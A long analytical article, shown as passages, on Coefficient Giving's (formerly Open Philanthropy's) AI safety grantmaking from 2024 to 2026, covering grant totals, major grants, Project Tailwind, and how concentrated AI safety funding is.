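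The new name does little to distance the organization from effective altruism. "Open Philanthropy" did not refer to the movement, and the "efficient" in "Coefficient" alludes to cost-effectiveness, one of the movement's central concerns. The public presentation suggests more distance, since the words "effective altruism" do not appear in the press release, Berger's launch essay or the article about the new name. Gertler's reassurance appeared on the movement's own site, where the people most likely to worry would read it.

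Berger was more direct in the interview with Smith ten months later, saying that the effective altruism label had "a lot of baggage" and had suffered many blows to its reputation. Berger still identified with the goal of using reason and evidence to help others as much as possible, but pointed out that many of the staff came from outside the movement. Berger also said that the organisation funded much of the movement's infrastructure.

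Coefficient Giving has thus distanced itself somewhat from the effective altruism label while continuing to fund the movement. This may reassure donors who dislike the label, but it is unlikely to satisfy critics who look at the grants. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (November 2026) argued that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists, an objection that a new name does not address.

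## What the organisation gave to AI safety from 2024 to 2026

While Open Philanthropy was recruiting other donors and changing its name, its AI safety grants grew faster than its giving as a whole. It committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

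These totals cover technical research into ways to make AI systems trustworthy and controllable, and security, which includes protecting AI models from theft. They also cover field-building, which means training people and supporting organisations that might do any of this work.

### The totals by type of work

Coefficient Giving has separately reported its spending on technical research for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting that from the larger totals gives a rough figure for everything else.

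| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $46 million | $157 million | Not separately reported |
| Security and field-building, by subtraction | $122 million | $194 million | Not separately reported |
| Total | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |

Technical research rose from about 27 per cent of the total to 45 per cent, and accounted for three fifths of the growth between the two years. Funding for other work also grew, by about 60 per cent.

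Funding for governance and policy is the hardest part to measure, because the description of these totals does not mention it. The totals may leave it out entirely, but they probably include at least some of it. The September announcement cited a grant to Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, as an example of the expansion. Muehlhauser, one of the two grantmakers who recommended that grant, has long worked on governance and policy.

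*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reached a higher total for 2025, about $400 million, by adding up published grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. One of those funds also pays for work unrelated to AI, so the extra $49 million may not all be policy spending.

The bulletin also found only 226 grants. Coefficient Giving reported more than 200 grants for technical research alone, which would leave at most 25 for training, policy and everything else in the two funds. That is implausibly few, so the public lists probably omit some grants or combine several into one entry.

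### Commitments and payments

The totals count money that Coefficient Giving promised each year, not necessarily what recipients received that year. Epoch AI's grant, for example, was $68 million over three years, or roughly $23 million a year. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have harmful aims, was to get more than $70 million over two years. If the 2026 total includes both grants in full, they add at least $138 million to it, but with equal annual payments the two organisations would receive only about $58 million in the first year.

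There is no matching public series for payments. The organisation's other figures for 2026 are also hard to reconcile with its AI total. As of September, it expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, had promised $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. These sums exceed the $2 billion that Smith reported it was on track to give away that year, even without counting grants for farm animals or scientific research. Either the $2 billion was a cautious estimate or some of the promised money will be paid after 2026.

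### Why technical research started slowly

In March 2025, Berger put the organisation's 2024 commitments to technical research at roughly $50 million, which the organisation later revised to $46 million. About $25 million went to projects developing better benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI agents. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics.

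Berger thought that the overall rate of spending had been "too slow" and that the organisation was now trying to catch up. He gave two main reasons:

- Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people. Ajeya Cotra, who managed the technical grants, decided in 2024 to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities. A search for an experienced outside researcher to take over failed, and Peter Favaloro took on the work late that year.
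- The results of earlier technical grants had been disappointing. Staff were then slow to recognise that better AI models were making such research more productive, because researchers could test predicted dangers on real systems.

Information security had a similar staffing problem. Open Philanthropy recognised early that it was important, but for several years nobody there was clearly responsible for it.

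Berger did not blame a lack of money or Good Ventures' exits. His account is credible partly because it reflects badly on his own organisation. If he is right, a second large donor would probably have made little difference to the organisation's technical grants in 2024 unless that donor had brought staff who could find and assess projects.

Field-building had been easier to fund when there was little research to support. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Its first cohort under that name had five fellows, and by 2026 it ran several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's annual letter that, according to MATS, over 80 per cent of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security. He also disclosed that his wife had joined the MATS staff.

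Open Philanthropy also recommended grants to smaller training programmes, including about $1 million for ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that alignment research requires. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### The 2025 request for proposals

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy called for technical research proposals, with at least $40 million, and possibly much more, to award over the following few months. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) argued that human-level AI might arrive within a decade and that the world should prepare for systems that pursue the wrong goals. By then, staff thought the field had enough useful lines of research and mainly lacked funding and talent.

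The request helped more than triple technical giving in 2025, and Open Philanthropy changed its approval process so the team could act faster. Open Philanthropy did not publish a separate total for the request's awards. The $157 million includes grants made in other ways, so it does not measure the effect of the request alone.

Through the request, Redwood Research received $1.1 million for work with outside researchers, according to Good Ventures' records. Redwood also received a $36 million grant in November 2025, according to Smith. That grant counts toward the 2025 total, although Smith reported it in September 2026.

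The nonprofit FAR.AI also received a grant of $28,675,000 in September 2025 for research and field-building, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* (2026), which draws on Coefficient Giving's grants database. If the $157 million includes this grant and Redwood's $36 million in full, the remaining technical grants averaged less than $500,000.

A typical academic award was probably about the size of one at the University of Waterloo, whose *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years for research on making AI agents safer and more reliable.

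FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), named Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its other main supporters. If the database figure is part of the same $30 million, Coefficient Giving may have provided as much as 95 per cent of it, which would leave FAR.AI almost entirely dependent on one funder despite having several.

### Grants for governance and policy

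In 2024 Open Philanthropy's governance team also issued its first request for proposals, which covered six subjects. There is no annual total for this work, so individual grants give the best idea of its scale. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, received $8.3 million for a programme on AI security and stability. Open Philanthropy also recommended about $5.4 million over four years for a programme on technical AI governance at the University of Oxford.

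Large policy grants continued after June 2024, even though Good Ventures would not fund some right-of-centre advocacy. Coefficient Giving later hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which suggests that it intended to stay involved in the field.

### The largest grants of 2026

Berger had warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Grantmakers were short of time, and helping to start new organisations takes more time per dollar than renewing existing grants. He was willing to accept slower growth in 2026 if it allowed more in 2027 and 2028.

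Six months later, the organisation expected its AI commitments to almost triple. It had shortened investigations, and a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff also encouraged strong grantees to ask for more, including larger budgets for computing and salaries. More than half of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient Giving had ever made for catastrophic risks came in the first eight or nine months of 2026.

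| Recipient | Amount | Period | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Not stated | $52 million is conditional |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years | To expand its work |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | A renewal, more than double the previous four years' support |
| Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute | $10 million | Not stated | An initial grant |

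Redwood's new grant is probably in addition to its $36 million from November 2025, because the September announcement described the new grant as recent and as covering "the next two years". But neither Coefficient Giving nor Smith explained how the two grants relate, so adding them together could count some money twice.

The grant to Resolution was the largest Coefficient Giving had ever made for AI safety, and it exceeded the organisation's entire technical research spending in 2025. Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, was about a month old when it announced the grant in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

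Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the base grant at $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, so about a third of the $160 million may never be paid. Resolution plans to pass a small part of the base grant on to other researchers and to shared services that the field relies on.

The money funds what Resolution calls semi-automated alignment research, in which AI systems help people develop theories and run small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution argues that AI has only recently become good enough to make real progress on theory. It wants to combine the care of academic research with the speed and computing budgets of AI companies. It also wants to pay well above academic salaries, though it will not match the shares that the leading companies offer.

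Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after the first conversation. Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wants to set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, and staff approved that grant twelve days after they first spoke. Open Philanthropy's investigations had typically taken one to three months, so Tsimerman's grant was unusually fast, while Resolution's was within the normal range despite its size.

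Deciding on such a large sum in six weeks carries some risk. Resolution had almost no track record as an organisation, so the decision must have rested heavily on its leader and plan. The conditions on the last $52 million limit how much Coefficient Giving could lose if hiring goes badly, but they do not depend on whether the research succeeds.

Coefficient Giving was also the only initial funder of Resolution, the biggest new organisation in its AI portfolio. Resolution said it hoped to raise larger sums from a mix of sources after it had shown some success, but for now it depends completely on Coefficient Giving.

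### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving's staff had been asking for new organisations for some time. Their *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* said funders did not receive promising applications for most of the work they wanted to see. It listed several gaps, including policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI development from theft and sabotage.

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, is a larger attempt to fill them. Coefficient Giving wants people to start ambitious projects that directly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and applicants can choose from its suggested ideas or propose their own. *About Project Tailwind* compares the institutions Coefficient Giving wants with aviation's incident investigators and finance's independent auditors.

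Founders have to build a team, explain how their project would reduce catastrophic AI risk, and work for years towards a result that is nearly impossible to measure. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, promising candidates submit a proposal, then pitch to staff in a short meeting, and should get a decision quickly. Coefficient Giving automatically rejects proposals that are unrelated to catastrophic AI risk or that its systems flag as AI-written.

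The project offers money at three stages:

- **Pre-seed:** $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months. The founders do not yet need a legal organisation.
- **Seed:** $2 million to $20 million to launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months.
- **Scale:** $20 million to $200 million or more, for an exceptional founding team or an organisation with a strong record.

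These are possible sizes for individual grants. Coefficient Giving has not announced a total budget for the project, and any money it awards through Tailwind is presumably part of its overall AI commitments. It also pays people who refer successful founders, runs a talent scout programme and works with other organisations on pitch days.

Tailwind will consider nonprofits and public-benefit corporations, which are companies with a legal duty to pursue a social purpose alongside profit. Coefficient Giving already invests in some companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. In October 2026 the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the foundation would receive any shares that Coefficient Giving gets in return for such investments. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep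 a financial interest in the companies, so that Coefficient Giving's AI policy work stays independent of them.

### Whose money it was

Coefficient Giving has not said how much of its AI money came from donors other than Good Ventures, and the September announcement does not name any donor behind the $1 billion.

Public records identify Good Ventures more clearly than any other contributor. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* includes the grant to the Center for a New American Security and $3.4 million to the University of California, Berkeley for a test of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Smith reported that most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving had given away across all causes came from Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune.

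By a rough estimate, Good Ventures provided at least about 70 per cent of the $519 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2024 and 2025. Outside donors gave about $300 million over those two years, but most of it went to global health, which left at most about $150 million for all other causes, including AI safety.

Good Ventures' real share was probably considerably higher, because some of that $150 million went to other causes, such as housing and innovation policy. Coefficient Giving's AI totals may also leave out grants that outside donors choose and pay for themselves. If so, those donors could have given more to AI safety than the totals show, but Good Ventures' share of the $519 million would be even higher.

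There is not enough information to calculate a similar limit for 2026. But Berger wrote in March that Good Ventures was "eager to accelerate their giving", and its commitments to other causes also rose sharply. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced on 30 November that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would provide $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations over three years. Good Ventures therefore most likely paid for most of the growth in AI safety funding too.

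Coefficient Giving has not announced a pooled fund for AI safety like the one for lead exposure, which has several named partners and a stated sum from Good Ventures. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund can take money from several donors, but without published amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether it works as a pooled fund in practice. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* does not mark Coefficient Giving as accepting donations, so small donors to AI safety generally have to look elsewhere.

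As in global health, Coefficient Giving spent rapidly partly because of the prospect of new donors. It argued that a grant made now is worth more than one made in two years, because nonprofits need time to hire and plan. But until the new donors arrive, spending rapidly increases the number of organisations that rely on Good Ventures.

### More money within narrower limits

AI safety did not lose funding overall after the June 2024 exits. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments rose by $183 million in 2025, more than six times the highest plausible annual value of the exits across all causes. Organisations whose work Good Ventures still supported could ask for far more than before.

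The growth did little for groups doing work that Good Ventures had decided not to fund. In December 2025, Lightcone was weeks from running out of money, even though Open Philanthropy had more than doubled its AI commitments that year. A larger budget could not solve that problem because Good Ventures had objected to the kind of work, not to its cost.

Coefficient Giving announced a new name for its AI programme in its *AI Program Update* (October 2025) and said "we are not exiting any grantmaking areas". The change closed no areas, and staff expected the programme to broaden over time, but rationality community building stayed closed.

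The narrower limits may have made it easier to approve grants faster. Once Moskovitz had ruled out whole areas, Good Ventures had less reason to examine each remaining grant, and staff could approve more of them on their own. Coefficient Giving did not give this as a reason for speeding up, so the connection is only plausible.

The bulletin lists Moskovitz, with Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund, among the first backers of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking fund that Habryka announced in 2026 with an expected $20 million to distribute. Moskovitz was therefore willing to fund a project of Habryka's, but the fund passes its money on to other applicants, so his contribution does not mean that Good Ventures would fund LessWrong again.

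## How concentrated AI safety funding was before and after

Coefficient Giving expected to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2024. Other funders also grew, and some large new ones appeared. The best available figures suggest that AI safety funding became more concentrated in 2025 and somewhat less so in 2026, but the 2026 figures are forecasts. How concentrated funding appears also depends on whether "funder" means the person who supplies the money or the organisation that decides where it goes.

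### Two measures

The simpler measure is the largest funder's share of the total:

Largest funder's share = largest funder's money ÷ all funders' money

This ignores how the rest is divided. If one funder gives 60 per cent, the other 40 per cent could come from a single rival or from forty small donors. The effective number of funders takes account of that difference:

Effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

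Here s₁ is the first funder's share of the total, written as a fraction, and n is the number of funders. Five equal funders give an effective number of 5. A 60–40 split between two funders gives 1.9, while one funder at 60 per cent and forty at 1 per cent each give 2.7. Squaring the shares gives large funders most of the weight, so replacing the 40 per cent funder with forty small ones raises the effective number by less than one.

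Suppose a field receives $100. Good Ventures gives $60 and a partner donor gives $10, both through Coefficient Giving. Three separate funders give $10 each.

| | Counted by donor | Counted by who directs the money |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 60%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Largest share | 60% | 70% |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Effective number | 2.5 | 1.9 |

If the partner raises its gift to $30, Good Ventures supplies only half of the $120, and the effective number of donors rises to 3. But Coefficient Giving then directs $90 of the $120, so the effective number counted by who directs the money falls to 1.7. An adviser with several donors can therefore make a field less reliant on one fortune but more reliant on one group of staff.

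More people can also gain a say in where money goes without any new donor. In 2026, Moskovitz put $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has its own recommenders, so more people helped decide where his money went.

It is harder to count who directs money than who pays. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), this usually meant advising donors on their own giving, not running pooled funds. A donor who follows this advice can appear in the records as a separate funder, so published figures probably understate Coefficient Giving's influence.

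*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but mostly depend on "a tiny number" of advisers. The author was recruiting for Coefficient Giving, so had a reason to stress the shortage.

### The last full year before the exits

AI safety was a very small field for most of the time Open Philanthropy had been funding it. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, cites earlier estimates of about $9 million in funding for the whole field in 2017 and $40 million in funding from effective altruists in 2019.

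For 2023, McAleese estimated what the three main funds gave:

- Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million, mostly from Tallinn.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, gave about $4.3 million.

Open Philanthropy provided 57 per cent of this $80.3 million. The effective number of funders was 2.1, so in practice the field had two funders, one of which gave 1.5 times as much as the other.

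About half of the Long-Term Future Fund's income usually came from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $3.1 million in 2023. McAleese left such grants out of Open Philanthropy's total in the overview's chart to avoid counting them twice. Counting half of the fund's AI grants as Good Ventures' money would raise Good Ventures' share to 60 per cent and lower the effective number to 2.0.

McAleese counted mainly research to reduce risks from advanced AI, while Coefficient Giving's totals for later years also include security and field-building, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Part of Open Philanthropy's apparent jump from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 is due to this change of definition.

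### From 2024 to 2026

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is the most useful source for later years. Its November 2026 edition lists 13 funders. The table below combines its figures with Coefficient Giving's own totals for AI safety. The bulletin's broader count for Coefficient Giving in 2025 was $409 million.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168m | $351m | $1,000m |
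| Longview Philanthropy | up to $30m | $60m | $200m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $41m | $35m | $64m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | up to $7m | $15m | $40m |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | about $5m | $1m | $4m |
| Macroscopic | No figure | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | No figure | $10m | $20m |
| Manifund | No figure | $6m | $8m |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | No figure | $100m |
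| Lightcone Commons | None | None | $45m |
| BlueDot Impact and GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | Almost none | $21m |
| Total | $251m | $508m | $1,602m |
| OpenAI Foundation, not in the total | None | None | $250m |

Several of the 2024 figures are indirect. Longview said that its 2025 giving was more than double the previous year's, so it gave less than $30 million in 2024. The $7 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund is an estimated all-time total minus the amounts for 2025 and 2026.

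It is fairer to compare 2024 and 2025 using only the first five rows. Three funders have figures for 2025 but not for 2024, so including them would make the field look more diverse in 2025 only because the list got longer.

| Year and funders counted | Coefficient Giving's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, five funders | 67% | 2.0 |
| 2025, the same five | 76% | 1.7 |
| 2026 forecast, the same five | 76% | 1.6 |
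| 2025, all eight with figures | 69% | 2.0 |
| 2026 forecast, all except the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 2.4 |
| 2026 forecast, including the OpenAI Foundation | 54% | 3.0 |

Among the five funders with figures for all three years, concentration rose in 2025 and then hardly changed. In the wider count, concentration fell in 2026 because of funders outside that group, especially Macroscopic and Astralis. This was mainly because new funders arrived and a smaller one grew quickly, not because the older alternatives caught up with Coefficient Giving.

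Gaps in the 2025 list make only a modest difference. Astralis raised and gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it gave $30 million in 2025 alone, Coefficient Giving's share that year would fall from 69 per cent to 65. Using the bulletin's figure of $409 million for Coefficient Giving would raise the share to 72 per cent.

### How far to trust the forecast

The 2026 figures are much less reliable than those for 2025. Some cover grants that funders have already recommended, while others are targets. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since removed, and Longview now says only that it expects to direct substantially more than in 2025. The summer edition of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had estimated $350 million for Longview by doubling the first-half growth in a running total on Longview's website. Coefficient Giving's share of the field would be 57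 per cent if Longview directed $350 million, and 68 per cent if Longview repeated its $60 million from 2025.

Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, which include animal welfare. Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60 million by August and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year, but a fund may not yet have granted all the money it has raised.

Coefficient Giving's share will fall from its 2025 level only if other funders give more than about three quarters of the $602 million forecast for them. If they give only half, its share will rise to 77 per cent and the effective number of funders will drop to 1.7. The forecast is plausible, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round alone recommended $63 million, but it is too early to treat the fall from 69 to 62 per cent as established.

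Coefficient Giving's billion-dollar figure also counts multi-year grants in full, which makes annual totals erratic. McAleese found that a five-year, $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre inflated Open Philanthropy's figure for 2021. Spreading the 2026 grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI over their terms would cut Coefficient Giving's 2026 total by about $80 million and lower its share to 60 per cent. The uncertainty about Longview affects the result more.

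A rougher calculation casts more doubt on how concentrated funding was in 2024. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times as much as on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, or two to three times the five-funder total. If Coefficient Giving's $168 million were its entire contribution to that larger total, its share would be only 22 to 37 per cent.

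The two figures probably cover different work, because Coefficient Giving's totals may leave out some policy grants and grants that other donors funded on its advice. The same appeal described Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, which suggests more than a quarter. Still, the gap suggests the list of five leaves out a good deal of money and 67 per cent is probably too high for 2024.

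### Counting the donors instead

Counting funding by donor instead of by organisation is difficult because Coefficient Giving does not publish Good Ventures' share of its AI grants. The limits derived earlier put that share at about 70 to 100 per cent for 2024 and 2025 combined. The following figures assume the same range for each year.

| | 2025 | 2026 forecast, without the OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
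| Good Ventures and Moskovitz's share | 48–69% | 46–65% |
| Effective number of donors | 2.0–4.1 | 2.3–4.7 |

The 2026 column includes Moskovitz's $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an expected $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. The lower effective numbers result from counting Longview, Astralis and similar organisations each as one donor. The higher ones result from treating their money, and the partner money at Coefficient Giving, as coming from many small donors.

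The ranges overlap almost entirely. If Good Ventures supplied the same proportion of Coefficient Giving's AI money in both years, its share of the field fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. That proportion is unpublished, and a change in it could easily outweigh this drop. So the evidence that decision-making was less concentrated in 2026 is stronger than the evidence that the field relies less on one fortune.

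The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving seems to have grown from $35 million to $64 million in a year, but nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz. Tallinn's part of the 2026 main round was $34 million. His total for the year may be higher, because the results of three smaller themed rounds had not yet been announced.

The effective number also doesn't account for the risk that one event could hurt all the donors. Chen (2026) suspected in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz both had a lot of their wealth tied to AI.

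### Totals that cover many years

Databases that go back further have larger totals but are worse for measuring change. The broadest is Trace, which the funding platform Manifund launched in August 2026. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion in AI safety funding from more than 700 funders. By 1 November the total was $3.5 billion, with more than 800 funders and 4,900 grants. The $700 million increase does not measure how fast the field grew, because the database's compilers add old grants as well as new ones.

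The number of funders is also a poor guide to concentration. A field with 800 funders can have an effective number of about 2 if one of them gives most of the money.

Trace includes estimates for funders that do not report their giving. It itemises only 9 per cent of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated $47 million. AI models assigned most of the database's cause labels, which Manifund warns may be inaccurate. The database also contains animal welfare grants, which were imported with the records from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds. Trace is good for looking up a recipient's history, but anyone calculating a funder's share has to check the labels, remove transfers between funders and decide which estimates to keep.

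Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field who maps its organisations and donors, found that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used this research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 has a larger total, $2.88 billion, and attributes about $2.03 billion of it, or 71 per cent, to Coefficient Giving. As a critic who wants to show that one network pays for the field, Weiss-Blatt has a reason to favour a high share, but this one is close to the 69 per cent calculated above for 2025. The two figures agree partly by coincidence, because the map combines past grants, transfers and projections.

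Projections probably account for a large part of Coefficient Giving's $2.03 billion figure. McAleese counted $336 million of AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy up to about 2024. Adding the organisation's own totals for 2024 and 2025 brings this to at most $855 million, and that sum may count the 2024 grants twice. Reaching $2 billion requires including most of the $1 billion expected for 2026, using a much wider definition of AI safety, or some of both.

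The effect on the share depends on whose projections the total contains. Suppose that $1 billion of it is Coefficient Giving's expected giving in 2026:

- If the total contains no projections for other funders, removing the $1 billion leaves Coefficient Giving with $1.03 billion out of $1.88 billion, or 55 per cent.
- If it also contains $600 million of other funders' projections, removing both leaves $1.03 billion out of $1.28 billion, or 80 per cent.

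Transfers between funders have a smaller effect. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Counting the same money under both names overstates the field's total funding and understates Coefficient Giving's share. If the map's total included $100 million of double-counted money under other funders' names, removing it would raise Coefficient Giving's share from 71 to 73 per cent.

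One unusual gift can matter more than any of this. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, about twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in total by the time of McAleese's count. McAleese left the gift out of the main chart. The institute's published grants for 2025 came to only $7 million, so the gift would barely show in a table of grants made that year. In a table of donations received since 2017, the donor could rank above Good Ventures as the field's largest funder for several years.

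### Governments, companies and the OpenAI Foundation

The shares so far leave out government spending and companies' own research. Including them lowers Open Philanthropy's share of the field considerably. McAleese's estimates for 2023 make it possible to add each in turn.

| Added to the 2023 count | Amount added | New total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main philanthropic funds | $80m | $80m | 57% |
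| Individual donors | $2m | $82m | 56% |
| Academic research, including American government grants | $11m | $93m | 49% |
| Grant programmes funded by AI companies | $20m | $113m | 41% |
| AI companies' own safety research | $32m | $145m | 32% |
| The British government's new AI taskforce | $127m | $272m | 17% |

The lower rows are less certain. McAleese estimated the companies' research spending at $19 million to $54 million, based on the size of their safety teams and the typical cost of an employee. The money for the two company grant programmes was announced in the last three months of 2023, so recipients probably spent most of it later. The British government's £100 million was also announced funding rather than one year's spending.

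Some of the government money also came from philanthropy. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over two years, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy.

The effective number of funders reaches about 5.5 when the companies' research is added, assuming the four companies spent equal amounts on it and each remaining line counts as one funder. Adding the British taskforce then lowers it to 3.7, because the government becomes the new dominant funder, with almost half the total.

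Whether to count company spending depends on the question. Nonprofits cannot apply for the money Anthropic spends on its own safety researchers, so company research does little to reduce their reliance on Coefficient Giving. But an account of who pays for all the world's safety research would be misleading if it left out the companies.

The borderline case that most affects the 2026 figures is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Including its expected $250 million lowers Coefficient Giving's share from 62 to 54 per cent and raises the effective number from 2.4 to 3.0. But that estimate rests on a June statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, with more to follow. By November it had not published a list of them. Counting only $130 million puts Coefficient Giving's share at 58 per cent.

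The foundation's money also covers protection against biological and cyber threats and the effects of AI on young people, so some of it may fall outside AI safety as other funders define it.

Newer company and government programmes add less. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed $250 million worth of computing power over five years, or about $50 million a year, to research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include several companies and philanthropies. Adding both to the 2026 forecast that includes the OpenAI Foundation would lower Coefficient Giving's share by about 2 percentage points, to 52 per cent. Including the full budgets of government institutes and company safety teams would lower it further.

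### What moved the share

Coefficient Giving's growth raised its share of AI safety funding, while the growth of other funders lowered it. The 2025 figures and the 2026 forecast, without the OpenAI Foundation, show how strong each effect was.

| | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|
| Actual figures for 2025 | 69% |
| Only Coefficient Giving grows to its 2026 level | 86% |
| Only the other funders grow to their 2026 level | 37% |
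| All of them grow | 62% |

Coefficient Giving's commitments almost tripled, rising by $649 million. Its share of the total still fell, because the other funders' combined giving almost quadrupled from a much smaller base, rising by $445 million.

Good Ventures' exits had little direct effect on these numbers. The exits cut at most about $28 million a year across all causes. Even if all of that money had been for AI safety, restoring it would have raised Coefficient Giving's share in 2025 only from 69 to 71 per cent.

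The exits may have had a larger indirect effect by encouraging other donors to enter. Open Philanthropy told prospective donors in October 2025 that some outstanding projects fell outside Good Ventures' scope, and that it could typically recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next AI safety grant Good Ventures would make. Open Philanthropy was trying to attract donors when it gave those figures, but one would expect such a gap when a dominant funder rules out good projects and nobody else has enough money to fund them all.

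Money that partners give through Coefficient Giving lowers Good Ventures' share of AI safety funding but not Coefficient Giving's, because Coefficient Giving's staff still direct the grants. If partners had supplied 20 per cent of Coefficient Giving's AI money in 2025, as they did across all causes, Good Ventures would have accounted for 55 per cent of AI safety funding instead of 69.

Money from new partners can also increase Good Ventures' giving. Many of Open Philanthropy's leading grantees wanted less than half of their funding to come from any one source. For a group near that limit, each dollar from another donor could allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more, and Open Philanthropy sometimes offered formal one-for-one matches. An organisation might then double its budget and become less vulnerable to losing one funder, while Good Ventures' share of the budget stayed at about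 half.

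## Whether more donors means more independent donors

The effective number of funders counts two donors who give equal amounts as two, even if they take the same advice, suffer from each other's scandals and own shares in the same company. AI safety's effective number may have risen to 2.4 in 2026, but a single mistake, scandal or stock market crash could still affect most of the money at once.

### Shared advice

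In the June 2024 discussion of Good Ventures' exits, Habryka doubted that a new large philanthropist should give through Open Philanthropy, although he thought its staff had a huge amount of knowledge and skill. The new donor would almost certainly be smaller than Good Ventures. The donor's grants would carry Open Philanthropy's name, so critics would hold them against Moskovitz even if his money had not paid for them. Habryka expected the staff to keep this in mind when advising the donor, who would have no clear way to tell whether the staff were protecting Moskovitz's reputation.

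Habryka thought that if a donor arrived with more than about $200 million, some of Open Philanthropy's staff should leave and set up a separate organisation, which could still share ideas with Open Philanthropy. He called this his best guess and was far from confident about it.

Moskovitz replied that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders, "not from structural control". He wanted Good Ventures to be one of several important donors to Open Philanthropy. He was willing to leave the board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less, and he would have been just as happy with several separate organisations. As far as he knew, he had never interfered with Open Philanthropy's existing partners. But he insisted on control over his own grants, and he accepted that the plan would fail if staff behaved as though he were still the only donor who mattered.

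Habryka was relieved by the offer but still thought other donors were unlikely to win enough of the staff's trust. His concern was that staff would avoid upsetting their main client without anyone having to overrule them, so adding votes to the board would not have solved the problem.

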